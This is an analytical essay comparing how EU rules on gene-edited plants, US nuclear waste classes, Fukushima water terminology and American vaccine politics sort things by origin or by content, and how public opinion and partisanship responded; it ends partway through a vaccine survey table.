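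The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two "new genomic techniques", or NGTs. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the plant's own species or from another that breeders could cross with it, if necessary by advanced conventional methods. Transgenic plants remain under the older GMO law.

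An NGT plant belongs to category 1 if it could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, which the law defines using limits that officials can check. With targeted mutagenesis, a developer may delete any number of nucleotides but may insert or substitute no more than 20 at a time, and may make no more than three changes in any one protein-coding sequence. With cisgenesis, the developer may insert or rearrange longer continuous sequences if they do not interrupt one of the plant's own genes or if the result already occurs in the gene pool. The plant may have at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. The developer must also not have intended the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Every other NGT plant belongs to category 2.

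Bread wheat makes a good test. It has six sets of chromosomes, and so six copies of a gene called *MLO*, which makes it vulnerable to powdery mildew, a fungal disease. Suppose a breeder uses CRISPR to delete ten nucleotides from each copy:

1. The method is targeted mutagenesis, so the wheat can count as an NGT plant. CRISPR's cutting protein comes from a bacterium, and if the breeder temporarily added its gene, no trace of that gene may remain.
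2. The size of the deletions does not matter.
3. Each copy of the gene has one change, and the limit is three.
4. The plant has six changes in all, even if every copy counts separately. The limit is 20 × 6 = 120.
5. Resistance to mildew is not an excluded trait.

The wheat qualifies for category 1. Small alterations to the example produce quite different results.

| Wheat | Genetic change | Legal treatment |
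|---|---|---|
| Mildew-resistant, edited | Deletion of 10 nucleotides in each of six gene copies | Category 1 |
| Mildew-resistant, edited | Insertion of 25 artificial nucleotides in each copy | Category 2, because the insertion exceeds 20 |
| Weedkiller-tolerant, edited | Substitution of one nucleotide in each copy of another gene | Category 2, because of the trait |
| Weedkiller-tolerant, from chemical mutagenesis | The same substitution | Exempt from GMO rules |
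| Insect-resistant, transgenic | Insertion of a Bt gene from a bacterium | Older GMO law |

A developer who wants category 1 status must submit DNA data, evidence linking the changes to the intended trait and a declaration that the trait is not excluded. Before a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the application. If neither the Commission nor another state objects in the following 20 days, the authority must issue its decision within another ten working days. For a plant that goes straight to market, the European Food Safety Authority checks the application and the Commission decides. In both cases, officials check only whether the plant meets the criteria and do not assess its risks.

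After that, category 1 plants are largely free of GMO rules. They appear in a public database and their seed carries the label "NGT-1", but food made from them needs no label. Organic farmers may not use them, although accidental traces do not break the organic rules. General food law still applies, and the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) points out that this includes emergency measures against a serious risk to health or the environment.

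Category 2 plants need authorisation and a risk assessment, though officials can ask for less data than for a transgenic crop. Their products must carry GMO labels and be traceable through the supply chain. Developers must normally monitor environmental effects after release, and any member state may ban cultivation on its territory. Small companies pay lower fees, and plants with useful traits such as drought tolerance can get a faster assessment.

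### Why weedkiller tolerance is different

The genetic test does not explain why weedkiller-tolerant plants are excluded from category 1. The weedkiller-tolerant wheat in the table fails with a single substitution in each gene copy, a smaller change than the deletions allowed in the mildew-resistant wheat. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), which sets out the national governments' position, describes the list of excluded traits as "sustainability-related criteria", separate from the criteria of equivalence to conventional plants. It also records that the governments accepted the exclusion of weedkiller tolerance that Parliament had included in its version, which makes the exclusion a political concession.

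The EU rule on weedkiller-tolerant plants does address a real hazard. The European Parliament and Council justify it by the danger that weeds will become resistant or that farmers will spray more, which also worried the National Research Council in 2010. But they acknowledge in the preamble that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". If weeds were the only concern, the same duties should apply to weedkiller-tolerant wheat from chemical mutagenesis, but the regulation doesn't impose them. A rule based on traits is possible, because Canadian regulators already assess plants with novel traits whatever the breeding method, and have reviewed weedkiller-tolerant crops from mutagenesis as well as transgenic ones.

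The law excludes insecticidal plants for a different reason, which is that the substances could harm pollinators and other useful insects. Existing Bt crops were never candidates for category 1, because their insecticide genes come from bacteria, so this exclusion matters only for insecticides that a plant could acquire from the breeders' gene pool. Within category 2, weedkiller tolerance disqualifies a plant from the faster assessment and other incentives, but producing an insecticide does not. Europe has brought back part of the experts' distinction between traits, but only for plants that breeders made with particular techniques. The EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes the new system as judging plants by their final genetic characteristics rather than their method of production.

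### The objections

Opponents dispute the idea that a plant can safely skip assessment because its DNA changes are small. In *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, an article for Inf'OGM, Meunier (2026) objects that category 1 plants will reach the market without a risk assessment or a published detection method, which he argues will make monitoring for harm impossible. He also objects that member states cannot ban their cultivation. The objection about risk has some force, because a limit on the number of edits restricts how much a genome changes but not what the changes do, and a single mutation can alter a plant's chemistry. The same is true of conventional breeding, though, so the argument supports closer checks on both kinds of plant at least as well as it supports special rules for edited ones.

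Other objections would stand even if every category 1 plant were harmless. Many opponents want consumers to have a choice. VLOG, a German trade association for food made without genetic engineering, cites a government survey in which 94 percent of German adults wanted labels on NGT food. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents the organic sector, argued in *Council reached worrisome position on NGT Proposal* that labels on seed would not be enough without tracing through the whole supply chain. Opponents also worry that a few large companies could use patents to control edited varieties and demand payment from farmers whose fields picked up the genes by accident. To address that concern, the final law includes disclosure requirements, a voluntary code of conduct and a group of experts. In 2024 Parliament had asked for much more, including labels on food and a ban on patents for these plants,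 but elections that year changed its membership. Attempts to restore those demands failed in 2026.

Supporters and critics disagreed over whether to call the new plants GMOs. Inf'OGM writes "GMO/NGT" and critics speak of "new GMOs", which keeps the plants in the category people already distrust. Silvia Sardone, who spoke in the debate for the right-wing Patriots group, said that its members "remain opposed" to GMOs but that NGTs were "entirely different". This distinction allowed her to support the new plants without dropping the group's opposition to GMOs. Farm organisations had less need of that argument. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and agricultural cooperatives, called the vote a "landmark decision".

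Dividing the category took nearly eight years after the court's ruling. It required a technology that did not fit the old definition, a new name, and concessions on traits, organic farming and patents. Scientific advice alone had not been enough, since the arguments for judging products instead of processes had existed for decades.

### Does "GMO" mean anything?

Alan McHughen, a plant biotechnologist, has long argued that "GMO" is not a meaningful category of risk. In *A critical assessment of regulatory triggers for products of biotechnology* (2016), he holds that a crop's hazards come from its traits, so a regulator who looks at the technique will examine harmless plants and miss dangerous ones. Giovanni Tagliabue went further in 2015 and called GMO a "pseudo-category". The wheat example supports them, because two plants with the same DNA present the same risk in the same field, even if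 the law classifies them differently.

Jennifer Kuzma, who studies the governance of biotechnology, replied to this kind of argument in *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering* (2016). She argued that neither approach is purely scientific, because each carries a judgment about how much oversight a new technology deserves. People who prefer to regulate products tend to want less regulation than people who prefer to regulate processes. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, had made a related point in *Designs on Nature* (2005), which compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. A focus on products limits debate to the physical harm a particular item might do, while a focus on process leaves room to ask whether scientists know enough about the technology, who controls it and whether society wants it.

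The two sides are partly answering different questions. McHughen is right that technique does not determine how dangerous a finished plant is. But regulators have to choose which plants to examine before they know how dangerous each one is, and technique can be a rough guide to novelty, since a transgene can give a plant a protein that its species has never made. How many harmless plants they should examine to catch one harmful plant depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is not a biological question. Kuzma's claim about motives is true only as a tendency, since Canada's product-based system is stricter than the EU's about some products of mutagenesis.

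To be useful in practice as a risk distinction, "GMO" has to help identify a remedy. Labels can let shoppers who object to the technique itself avoid these foods, but the category does little to help a regulator choose between a refuge for insects, a weed-control plan and an allergy test.

### American opinion

In the United States, Democrats and Republicans have mostly agreed about GM food. *When Is A War on Science Partisan?*, from the National Center for Science Education, found in a 2006 national survey that about a third of liberals would not eat it, almost the same share as among conservatives. A table in Discover's *Do liberals oppose genetically modified organisms more than conservatives?* puts refusal at 30 percent among both liberals and moderates and 31 percent among conservatives. In the mid-2010s, the Pew Research Center found no statistically significant difference by party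 or ideology in views of whether GM food was safe.

In 2012 the California Democratic Party endorsed Proposition 37, a ballot measure to require labels on GM food, and the state's Republican Party opposed it. No partisan gap followed among voters, although one should have if cues from political elites always worked. Nor were people who distrust industry more afraid of GM food, as cultural cognition would predict they'd be. One possible reason for both results is that national leaders rarely campaigned on the subject, so few voters received a cue.

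Opinion on GM food could still become more negative without dividing by party. The Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy, 59% know very little* (2020) summarises a Pew survey from October 2019 in which 51 percent thought GM food was worse for health than other food, 41 percent thought it made no difference and 7 percent thought it was better. Views had become more negative between 2016 and 2018 and then levelled off. Purdue University's *Americans on both sides come together over food policy* (2020) describes surveys on food policy in general, in which Republicans and Democrats moved closer together in several areas between 2011 and 2018 as both came to favour more government intervention.

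In the newest figures, from February 2026, 33 percent of retired Americans and 39 percent of others agreed that GM food was safe to eat (Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues 2026, *Consumer Food Insights*). Retirees made up 31 percent of the sample, so about 37 percent of all respondents agreed. In the same survey, 24 percent of retirees and 31 percent of others agreed that food containing deoxyribonucleic acid was unsafe. That is the full name of DNA, which is in almost everything people eat. Respondents may have reacted to an alarming chemical name, but people who react that way are unlikely to have a settled view on whether a 20-nucleotide edit differs from a transgene. The survey did not break these answers down by party.

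A partisan gap might now open with conservatives, unexpectedly, as the more suspicious side. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement, which grew out of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s endorsement of Donald Trump in 2024, has brought suspicion of the food industry into a Republican administration. Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, reports a survey in which 76 percent of very conservative participants viewed the movement positively, compared with 46 percent of very liberal ones. *Food System Beliefs of Make America Healthy Again Supporters* (Kalaitzandonakes, Ellison and Coppess, 2025) found that Trump voters were much more likely to support the movement, and that 35 percent of supporters were very worried about food additives, compared with 22 percent of everyone else. Yet 76 percent of supporters considered American food safe in general, compared with 69 percent of everyone else.

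Rozansky (2026) reports on two surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center carried out that year, which found that one in four Americans supports the MAHA movement but three times as many share its food-related worries. CIDRAP's *KFF poll shows 41% of US adults back MAHA agenda* gives a higher estimate of support and reports that about two-thirds of supporters were Republicans aligned with Trump. But 75 percent of all respondents wanted more regulation of food additives, and 64 percent wanted more regulation of farm pesticides.

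None of these results shows that MAHA has changed opinion on GM food, because additives and pesticides are separate issues. The closest link is the weedkiller glyphosate. In April 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found strong support for banning it. Support was weaker among independents, which would be unexpected if the issue had simply divided left from right. Farmers also spray glyphosate on land without GM crops, so wanting to ban it is closer to the experts' distinction between traits than a general fear of GMOs is. This opinion may not be firm, though, since most respondents said they had heard relatively little about glyphosate in recent months.

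## Why do legal classes of nuclear waste often fail to track how dangerous the waste is?

American law defines high-level nuclear waste mainly by the process that produced it, much as European law defines a GMO by the technique breeders used. The process, called reprocessing, dissolves used reactor fuel to recover plutonium and uranium. The leftover liquid is usually intensely radioactive. It also contaminates pumps, tools and rinse water, some of which are no more radioactive than waste that companies may legally bury near the surface.

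The danger from waste depends largely on its activity, meaning how many of its atoms decay each second, and on its half-life, the time it takes for half of them to decay:

fraction remaining after *t* years = (1/2)^(*t* / half-life)

Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and plutonium-239 has one of about 24,000 years, so after 300 years about 0.1 percent of the caesium remains, compared with 99 percent of the plutonium. Fences and guards might keep people away from buried caesium until nearly all of it has decayed, but no government can promise to guard plutonium for long enough.

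### Sorting by content

In its safety guide GSG-1, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts waste by activity and half-life, regardless of origin. Each class corresponds to a method of disposal.

| Class | Typical content | Disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Negligible radioactivity | No special measures |
| Very short-lived | Half-lives of about 100 days or less | Storage for up to a few years, until it decays |
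| Very low level | Slightly radioactive soil and rubble | Landfill |
| Low level | Mostly short-lived material | Engineered site, down to about 30 metres |
| Intermediate level | More long-lived material, little heat | Tens to a few hundred metres down |
| High level | Large amounts of short- and long-lived material, usually giving off heat | Usually several hundred metres down or more |

"Short-lived" here means a half-life of less than about 30 years, and many countries assume they can control a disposal site for about 300 years. The guide sets no universal threshold between low-level and intermediate-level waste, because a safe limit depends on the site. For long-lived radionuclides (radioactive forms of an element) that emit alpha particles, some countries allow low-level waste to average 400 becquerels (decays per second) per gram, with up to 4,000 per gram in a single package.

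### The American classes

The United States does not classify nuclear waste on a single scale. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 defines high-level waste as "the highly radioactive material resulting from the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel". This includes the liquid from reprocessing, and solids made from that liquid if they contain fission products "in sufficient concentrations". The Act gives no numerical threshold for "highly radioactive" or "sufficient concentrations". The Department of Energy (2019), which manages the waste from nuclear weapons production, said its practice was to treat all its reprocessing waste as high-level until a technical assessment showed otherwise. Spent fuel that has not been reprocessed is a separate class, but the Act sends it to the same kind of deep repository as high-level waste.

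Transuranic waste contains elements heavier than uranium, chiefly plutonium. To qualify, it must contain more than 100 nanocuries (3,700 becquerels) per gram of such elements with half-lives longer than 20 years. The threshold was 10 nanocuries per gram until 1984, so waste with 50 nanocuries per gram left the class that year although its contents had not changed.

Low-level waste is mostly defined as whatever the other waste categories leave out. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Waste classification* divides it into Classes A, B and C, using limits for particular radionuclides. Class B waste must be in a stable form, and Class C waste must also be protected against accidental digging. Waste above the Class C limits generally cannot be buried near the surface.

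| Radionuclide | Class A limit | Class B limit | Class C limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium-90, curies per cubic metre | 0.04 | 150 | 7,000 |
| Caesium-137, curies per cubic metre | 1 | 44 | 4,600 |
| Long-lived alpha-emitting transuranics, nanocuries per gram | 10 | No separate limit | 100 |

For a mixture, officials divide each concentration by its limit and add the results, which must come to less than 1. Imagine two solid blocks of one cubic metre, each containing 3,000 curies of strontium-90 and 2,000 of caesium-137. For Class C, the sum is:

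3,000/7,000 + 2,000/4,600 = 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.86

If the first block consists of old industrial radiation sources, it is Class C waste and can go to a near-surface site. If the second block was made from reprocessing liquid, the Energy Department would usually keep it for a deep repository, although it is exactly as dangerous as the first. Something close to this has happened at Hanford, a former plutonium plant in Washington State, where workers separated some strontium and caesium from the waste and sealed it in capsules. Companies then leased the capsules as radiation sources.

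Such overlaps are limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Radioactive Waste Streams* (2006), glass made from high-level waste at the Savannah River weapons site in South Carolina ranged from 6,700 to 250,000 curies per cubic metre. The bottom of that range is below the Class C limit for pure strontium, but an equal mixture of strontium and caesium at that activity would exceed the combined limit by about 20 percent, and any plutonium could also rule it out. Most of this glass is therefore dangerous by any standard. Low activity also does not always make shallow burial safe. Transuranic waste averages roughly 50 to 150 curies per cubic metre, far less than some Class C waste, but belongs deep underground because its plutonium stays radioactive for so long.

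### One mountain in Nevada

The classes became a political issue because they determined which places would receive the waste. The 1982 Act required the Energy Department to compare possible repository sites, and provided for a second repository so that one region would not have to take all the waste. In 1986 the department chose finalists in Nevada, Texas and Washington State, and suspended its search for a second site after protests in eastern and midwestern states. A year later Congress ended the comparison and made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate. The House speaker was from Texas and the majority leader was from Washington, while Nevada had a small congressional delegation and no nuclear power plants.

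Opposition in Nevada to the Yucca Mountain repository came from both parties. The legislature banned the storage of high-level waste in 1989, and in 2002 the state's Republican governor, Kenny Guinn, vetoed a Republican president's decision to proceed. Congress overrode him with votes from both parties. Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, helped persuade the Obama administration to abandon the project in 2010. Views of nuclear power differed by party nationally, but the main division over this repository was between Nevada and the rest of the country. Within Nevada, officials in Nye County, which contains the mountain, were much more willing to consider the project than the state government was.

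The 1987 decision greatly increased the consequences of classifying waste as high-level, though it did not change the definition. The only authorised destination never opened, so waste with that label had nowhere to go, and anyone who wanted to move it had a reason to dispute the label.

Transuranic waste did get a repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), which began accepting waste in 1999. It lies about 650 metres down in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Federal law limits it to transuranic waste from defence work and bans high-level waste and used fuel. Geography affected opinion here too. Many people in Carlsbad wanted the jobs, while opposition was stronger in Santa Fe, which lay on a transport route.

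New Mexico's leaders did not want the plant to become a substitute for Yucca Mountain, so the state's permit excludes any waste that officials have ever managed as high-level, unless the state specifically approves it. A drum's eligibility therefore depends as much on how it was classified in the past as on what it contains. Similarly, under the defence restriction, a drum from a weapons plant may be eligible while one with the same plutonium from a private company is not.

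Commercial waste above the Class C limits had no disposal site. Power Magazine's *NRC Charts a Disposal Path for Nuclear Waste* explains that the official plan was to put it in a deep repository, which was never built. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Update to Radioactive Waste Disposal Rules* offered an alternative that would let operators accept a broader range of waste if risk analyses of their own sites showed they could do so safely.

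### Ten thousand images

People opposed to a repository were rarely thinking about these classes. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) describes surveys that asked 3,334 Americans what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. The respondents, from Nevada, southern California, Phoenix and the country as a whole, gave exactly 10,000 answers. More than 56 percent fell into two categories of negative words, and the most common answers were "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution". Only 37 answers were "safe", and 232 concerned war, weapons and other military subjects.

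The answers varied little with age, education or political views, although in the experiment people's values influenced whom they accepted as an expert on nuclear waste. Both can be true because people can share a dread of something and still disagree about which scientist to believe.

Many people also distrusted the Energy Department. Nationally, 68 percent doubted that it would promptly disclose accidents at its waste facilities, and Slovic and his co-authors attributed much of the distrust to decades of leaks and mishandled waste at weapons sites. The share of Nevadans who would vote against Yucca Mountain rose from 69 percent in 1989 to 80 percent in the follow-up surveys of 1990 and 1991. Kasperson (2011), a co-author of the social amplification paper, told Congress that trust is hard to regain partly because people who dislike a technology tend to see its risks as high and its benefits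 as low.

The survey questions did not specify what the repository would hold, so the results cannot show whether people distinguished used fuel from transuranic waste. They suggest that a more precise definition would not have reassured many Nevadans, because they distrusted the officials who would apply it.

### High-level by origin or by content?

The Energy Department first tried to narrow the high-level class long before 2019. A 1999 order let it treat some waste as "incidental" to reprocessing, usually after removing key radionuclides as far as was practical. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to a plan to leave residue in Savannah River's tanks under cement grout. A federal court ruled in 2003 that the order violated the 1982 Act. An appeals court threw out that ruling the next year, but Congress had already written a similar procedure into law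 for South Carolina and Idaho. The law did not cover Washington State, where Hanford has about 53 million gallons of waste in 177 tanks.

In June 2019 the department announced a broader interpretation of the Act. Reprocessing waste would no longer count as high-level if it met either of two criteria:

1. It is within the Class C limits and meets the safety standards of the disposal site.
2. It does not need a deep repository, and a model of how radioactivity could escape from the chosen site shows that disposal there would meet the standards.

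The department argued on legal grounds that Congress would not have written "highly radioactive" if it had meant all reprocessing waste. On technical grounds, it argued that origin has no effect on risk and that companies already bury Class C waste safely near the surface. The idea had support outside the Trump administration. An expert commission set up under President Obama had complained in 2012 that American classes depended too much on the source of waste, and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed in principle that waste could be classified by its content.

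Critics replied that the definition was circular, because waste would be high-level if it needed a deep repository and would need a deep repository if it was high-level. The objection is weak against the first criterion, which uses published limits, but stronger against the second, because the department that owns the waste would also judge whether it needed deep burial. A commercial site would still have to satisfy its own regulator, though.

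In *Hanford Holistic Settlement Released*, Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group in the Pacific Northwest, also accuses the department of relabelling waste to save money. Saving money was certainly part of the motive. The Department of Energy's *HLW Interpretation Overview* lists lower costs to taxpayers among the benefits, and GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, published by Congress's auditors in October 2026, estimates that cleaning up the department's sites could last until 2100 and cost up to $840 billion. But a cheaper method can still be safe. A more specific worry is that the 2019 interpretation dropped the requirement to remove radionuclides first, so more radioactivity could end up in shallow sites than under the older procedure.

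The department has rarely used the interpretation. In September 2020 it sent eight gallons of wastewater from Savannah River to a commercial site in Andrews County, Texas, and in 2023 it approved the same site for some contaminated equipment. The Department of Energy's *Technical Evaluation Report for Non-High-Level Radioactive Waste (Non-HLW) Determination* (2023) explains that a drill string used to sample a waste tank met the limits for Class B, while pumps and bubblers from the plant that makes the glass met the limits for Class C. The department had been managing all of this equipment as high-level waste. As of April 2026, its online list of actions showed none after the 2023 approval.

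These small decisions drew much less attention than the definition had. The department received 5,555 comments on its proposed interpretation, about 360 of them distinct, but only three organisations commented on its draft environmental study of the equipment.

The interpretation survived a change of party in the White House. *DOE Affirms Its Decision to Treat Some High Level Waste* (Barber, 2021) reported that Jennifer Granholm, President Biden's energy secretary, upheld her Republican predecessor's policy. Resistance came instead from places with a lot of waste. *DOE's high-level reinterpretation not included in holistic agreement at Hanford* (Weapons Complex Monitor, 2024) reported that politicians in Washington State opposed using the interpretation at Hanford, and the Washington Department of Ecology (2025) announced in January that the Energy Department had agreed not to use it there.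 People living near the waste had a stake in the definition, but they did not all want the same one. The Energy Communities Alliance, which represents local governments near the department's sites, objected to the concession at Hanford and asked for an independent study of its effects.

The older "incidental" procedure remains available at Hanford, where classification is not the only source of conflict. Beaver (2026), in *Hanford grout's clay-like appearance draws scrutiny*, reported that photographs of grouted waste had led watchdog groups to question its consistency, while federal officials said it met the safety requirements for transport.

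### "Treated" or "contaminated" water

At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, water becomes radioactive as it cools the damaged fuel. The plant's owner, TEPCO, filters out most radionuclides but cannot practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water. TEPCO stored the filtered water in more than a thousand tanks, and the government called it "treated water".

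At first, "treated water" meant any water TEPCO had filtered, however contaminated it remained. In 2018 TEPCO acknowledged that more than four-fifths of the treated water in its tanks still exceeded legal limits for substances other than tritium. In April 2021, when the government approved a plan to release the water into the sea, it narrowed the term to water that passed a test like the American one for mixtures. The concentration of each radionuclide except tritium is divided by its legal limit, and the results must add up to less than 1. TEPCO would refilter water that failed. It would dilute water that passed until the tritium was below 1,500 becquerels per litre, a fortieth of Japan's legal limit.

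Japan began releasing the Fukushima water in August 2023, after the IAEA had concluded that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. China called it "nuclear-contaminated water" and banned Japanese seafood. Chinese officials objected to where the water came from, arguing that water from melted reactor cores was fundamentally different from the tritium-bearing water that ordinary nuclear plants discharge. Japan's government argued that the water should be judged by what it contained. When its agriculture minister said "contaminated water" in public, the prime minister made him apologise.

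The words "contaminated" and "treated" can both obscure whether water has passed the test, which is the distinction that matters for safety. "Contaminated" covers both water that has passed and water straight from the reactors. Before 2021, Japan also used "treated" for water that would have failed. Japan's 2021 definition corrected this, but anyone who remembered the old one had some reason to be wary of the word.

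Much of this dispute was between countries, but in South Korea it also followed party lines. The conservative government considered replacing its official term, "contaminated water", with one that mentioned treatment, while opposition leader Lee Jae-myung preferred "nuclear wastewater".

### Why Finland and Sweden got further

Finland and Sweden both plan to seal used fuel in copper canisters more than 400 metres down in bedrock. In 2000, the council of Eurajoki, a Finnish municipality that already had nuclear reactors, voted 20 to 7 in favour of hosting a repository. Parliament approved the project the next year by 159 votes to 3. The developer, Posiva, received a construction licence in 2015 and applied for an operating licence in 2021. In 2022, Sweden's government approved a repository beside the existing nuclear plant at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, and construction began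 in January 2025.

Precise categories probably do not explain this progress. Officials in both countries largely avoided the American argument over what "high-level" means, because neither country has a large stock of reprocessing waste from weapons. But used fuel is a clear category in American law too, and that did not help Yucca Mountain. WIPP opened even though its legal limits depend partly on whether waste came from defence work. Sweden's categories were much the same when the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå rejected a repository in referendums in 1995 and 1997 as when Östhammar accepted one.

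Consent by the host community or state fits the outcomes better. Finnish law gives the host municipality an absolute veto, and Swedish law gives it a veto that the government can override only in exceptional circumstances. After the two northern municipalities refused, the Swedish developer looked elsewhere. Nevada could also refuse, but Congress could overrule it by a simple majority and did. New Mexico had no comparable veto over WIPP, though Congress had told the Energy Department to consult the state. New Mexico used its permit to control what the plant accepted, and until 2006 it allowed only waste with fairly low radiation at the surface of the container.

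Trust is harder to separate from consent. Finns generally trust their nuclear regulator, and people in Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived beside reactors for decades, with neighbours who worked there. Familiarity and jobs may have made them both more trusting and more willing to consent. Trust in scientists' assurances was not automatic even in Sweden, where an environmental court advised in 2018 that the developer needed more evidence about corrosion of the copper canisters. WIPP is an exception, because it opened under an Energy Department that many Americans distrusted. Enforceable limits based on the legal classes may have partly made up for that distrust. New Mexico's leaders could accept one kind of waste because they had some power to keep the others out.

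## Why did partisanship reach some vaccines and not others?

Americans were divided over nuclear waste mainly by where they lived, but they are increasingly divided by party over some vaccines and not others. In January 2026, at least eight in ten supporters of each party were confident that the measles and polio vaccines were safe for children, while Democrats were nearly three times as likely as Republicans to be confident about the COVID-19 vaccine.

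Experts assess vaccines separately because each has its own ingredients and side effects. The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) contains weakened live viruses. About one dose in 3,000 to 4,000 causes a seizure brought on by fever, which is frightening but usually harmless. The hepatitis B vaccine contains only a protein from the virus, and its main known danger is a severe allergic reaction, which occurs after about one dose in a million.

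Experts also distinguish an adverse event, which is any health problem that follows a shot, from an adverse reaction, which is a problem that the shot caused. Some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence, so researchers compare the number of cases with the number they would expect anyway:

estimated adverse reactions = adverse events observed − events expected without the vaccine

Suppose a million people get a shot, and in an ordinary week 12 people in a million have a seizure. If 12 of the vaccinated people have a seizure in the following week, there is no sign that the shot causes them. If 40 do, the shot may have caused about 28 of the seizures, although it is impossible to tell from the count which ones.

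Anyone may file a report with the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Viskupič and Wiltse (2025), in *No negative effect of mentioning COVID-19 vaccine in influenza vaccine encouragements*, cite research in which Republican states reported more adverse events after COVID-19 vaccination than Democratic states did. The same vaccines are unlikely to have caused many more reactions in Republican states, so at least part of the difference probably comes from what people noticed, blamed on the shot and reported.

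Whether a vaccine is safe is a separate question from whether a state should require it. A child with measles can infect a whole classroom, which is a reason to require vaccination for school. Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads mainly through sex, so someone could consider the HPV vaccine safe and still oppose a school mandate. In the United States, different bodies handle these questions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective enough to sell, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get it, and the states decide what schools require.

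### Hepatitis B and HPV

Hepatitis B and HPV can both spread through sex and cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV most often in the cervix. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little protest. When campaigners sought the same for the HPV vaccine after 2006, nearly every state that considered a mandate rejected it. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes much of the difference to how Merck introduced its HPV vaccine, Gardasil.

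The hepatitis B vaccine became a school requirement by the usual route. The CDC recommended it for all children in the 1990s, and state health boards added it to the list of required shots, using powers that legislatures had delegated to them. Legislators did not have to vote, so interest groups had little to campaign about. Kahan and Landrum infer that most parents heard about the vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen and trusted.

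Merck asked the FDA for fast-track approval of Gardasil, its HPV vaccine. The FDA reserves that process for treatments of serious diseases, and Gardasil qualified because of cervical cancer, so the agency reviewed it only for girls and women. It approved the vaccine in 2006. The CDC then recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12, because it does not help people who have already caught the virus. Parents therefore heard about a shot that only young girls would get, against a sexually transmitted infection, and magazine headlines linked it to promiscuity.

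Merck also paid for a national campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine. The campaign worked through Women in Government, which Kahan and Landrum describe as a group known for promoting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. In Texas, the company supported the Republican governor, Rick Perry, who ordered a mandate. Journalists uncovered Merck's contributions to Perry's campaign, and the legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Merck then stopped lobbying. Virginia, where the company had agreed to open a Gardasil plant, adopted a mandate, as did the District of Columbia.

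Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, calls these decisions "profit-driven" because Merck wanted to establish Gardasil before GlaxoSmithKline could sell a rival vaccine. He argues that without the fast track, the FDA would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls three years later, and private insurance and public programmes would have made them widely available without a mandate. But the vaccine has to be given before infection, and some girls would have caught the virus during those three years.

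Some opponents distinguished between approving a vaccine and requiring it. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose approval as long as legislatures did not mandate the vaccine. But an objection to a mandate can turn into a belief about safety. In their HPV experiment, Kahan and colleagues predicted that people with individualist values would see more medical risk in the vaccine because a mandate interferes with personal choice.

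The experiment, run in 2007 with 1,538 American adults, supports part of the argument about Merck. People with opposing values disagreed more about the vaccine's risks and benefits if they had read balanced arguments than if they had read none. Other participants read the arguments as the views of fictional experts whose values they could guess. Disagreement was greatest when each expert took the side that people with similar values already favoured, and it disappeared when the experts swapped sides. Whether the vaccine divided people could therefore depend on who seemed to support it.

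### Other possible explanations

A comparison of two vaccines cannot show which of Merck's decisions mattered most, because the company made them all at about the same time. The vaccines also differed in ways that had nothing to do with Merck. Hepatitis B spreads through blood and from mother to baby as well as through sex, so parents could accept the vaccine without thinking about their child's sex life. The hepatitis B vaccine was also more familiar. The FDA had licensed the first version in 1981, not in the late 1990s as Kahan and Landrum state, and the CDC recommended it for all infants about a decade later. It still caused controversy in France, which suspended hepatitis B vaccination in schools in 1998 after fears that it caused multiple sclerosis.

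Vaccination rates are weak evidence of what parents thought. Kahan contrasts hepatitis B coverage of about 90 percent with the 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys who had completed the HPV series. But most schools required the hepatitis B vaccine and not the HPV vaccine, and a requirement raises coverage even when parents have doubts. Rhode Island required the HPV vaccine through the ordinary administrative route in 2015, but parents had already had nine years to form an opinion of it.

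The politicians involved did not divide neatly by party either. A Republican governor ordered the Texas mandate, and a Democratic governor, Bill Richardson, vetoed one that New Mexico's legislature had passed. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, describes its explanation as "plausible and supported by empirical evidence", and two cases could not support a much stronger claim.

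### Five vaccines in one survey

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,426 American adults in January 2026. The table gives the percentage who were very or somewhat confident that each vaccine was safe for children.

| Vaccine | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 82 | 80 or more | 80 or more | Small |
| MMR | 81 | 80 or more | 80 or more | Small |
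| Hepatitis B | 70 | 85 | 61 | 24 |
| Flu | 65 | About 80 | 52 | Just under 30 |
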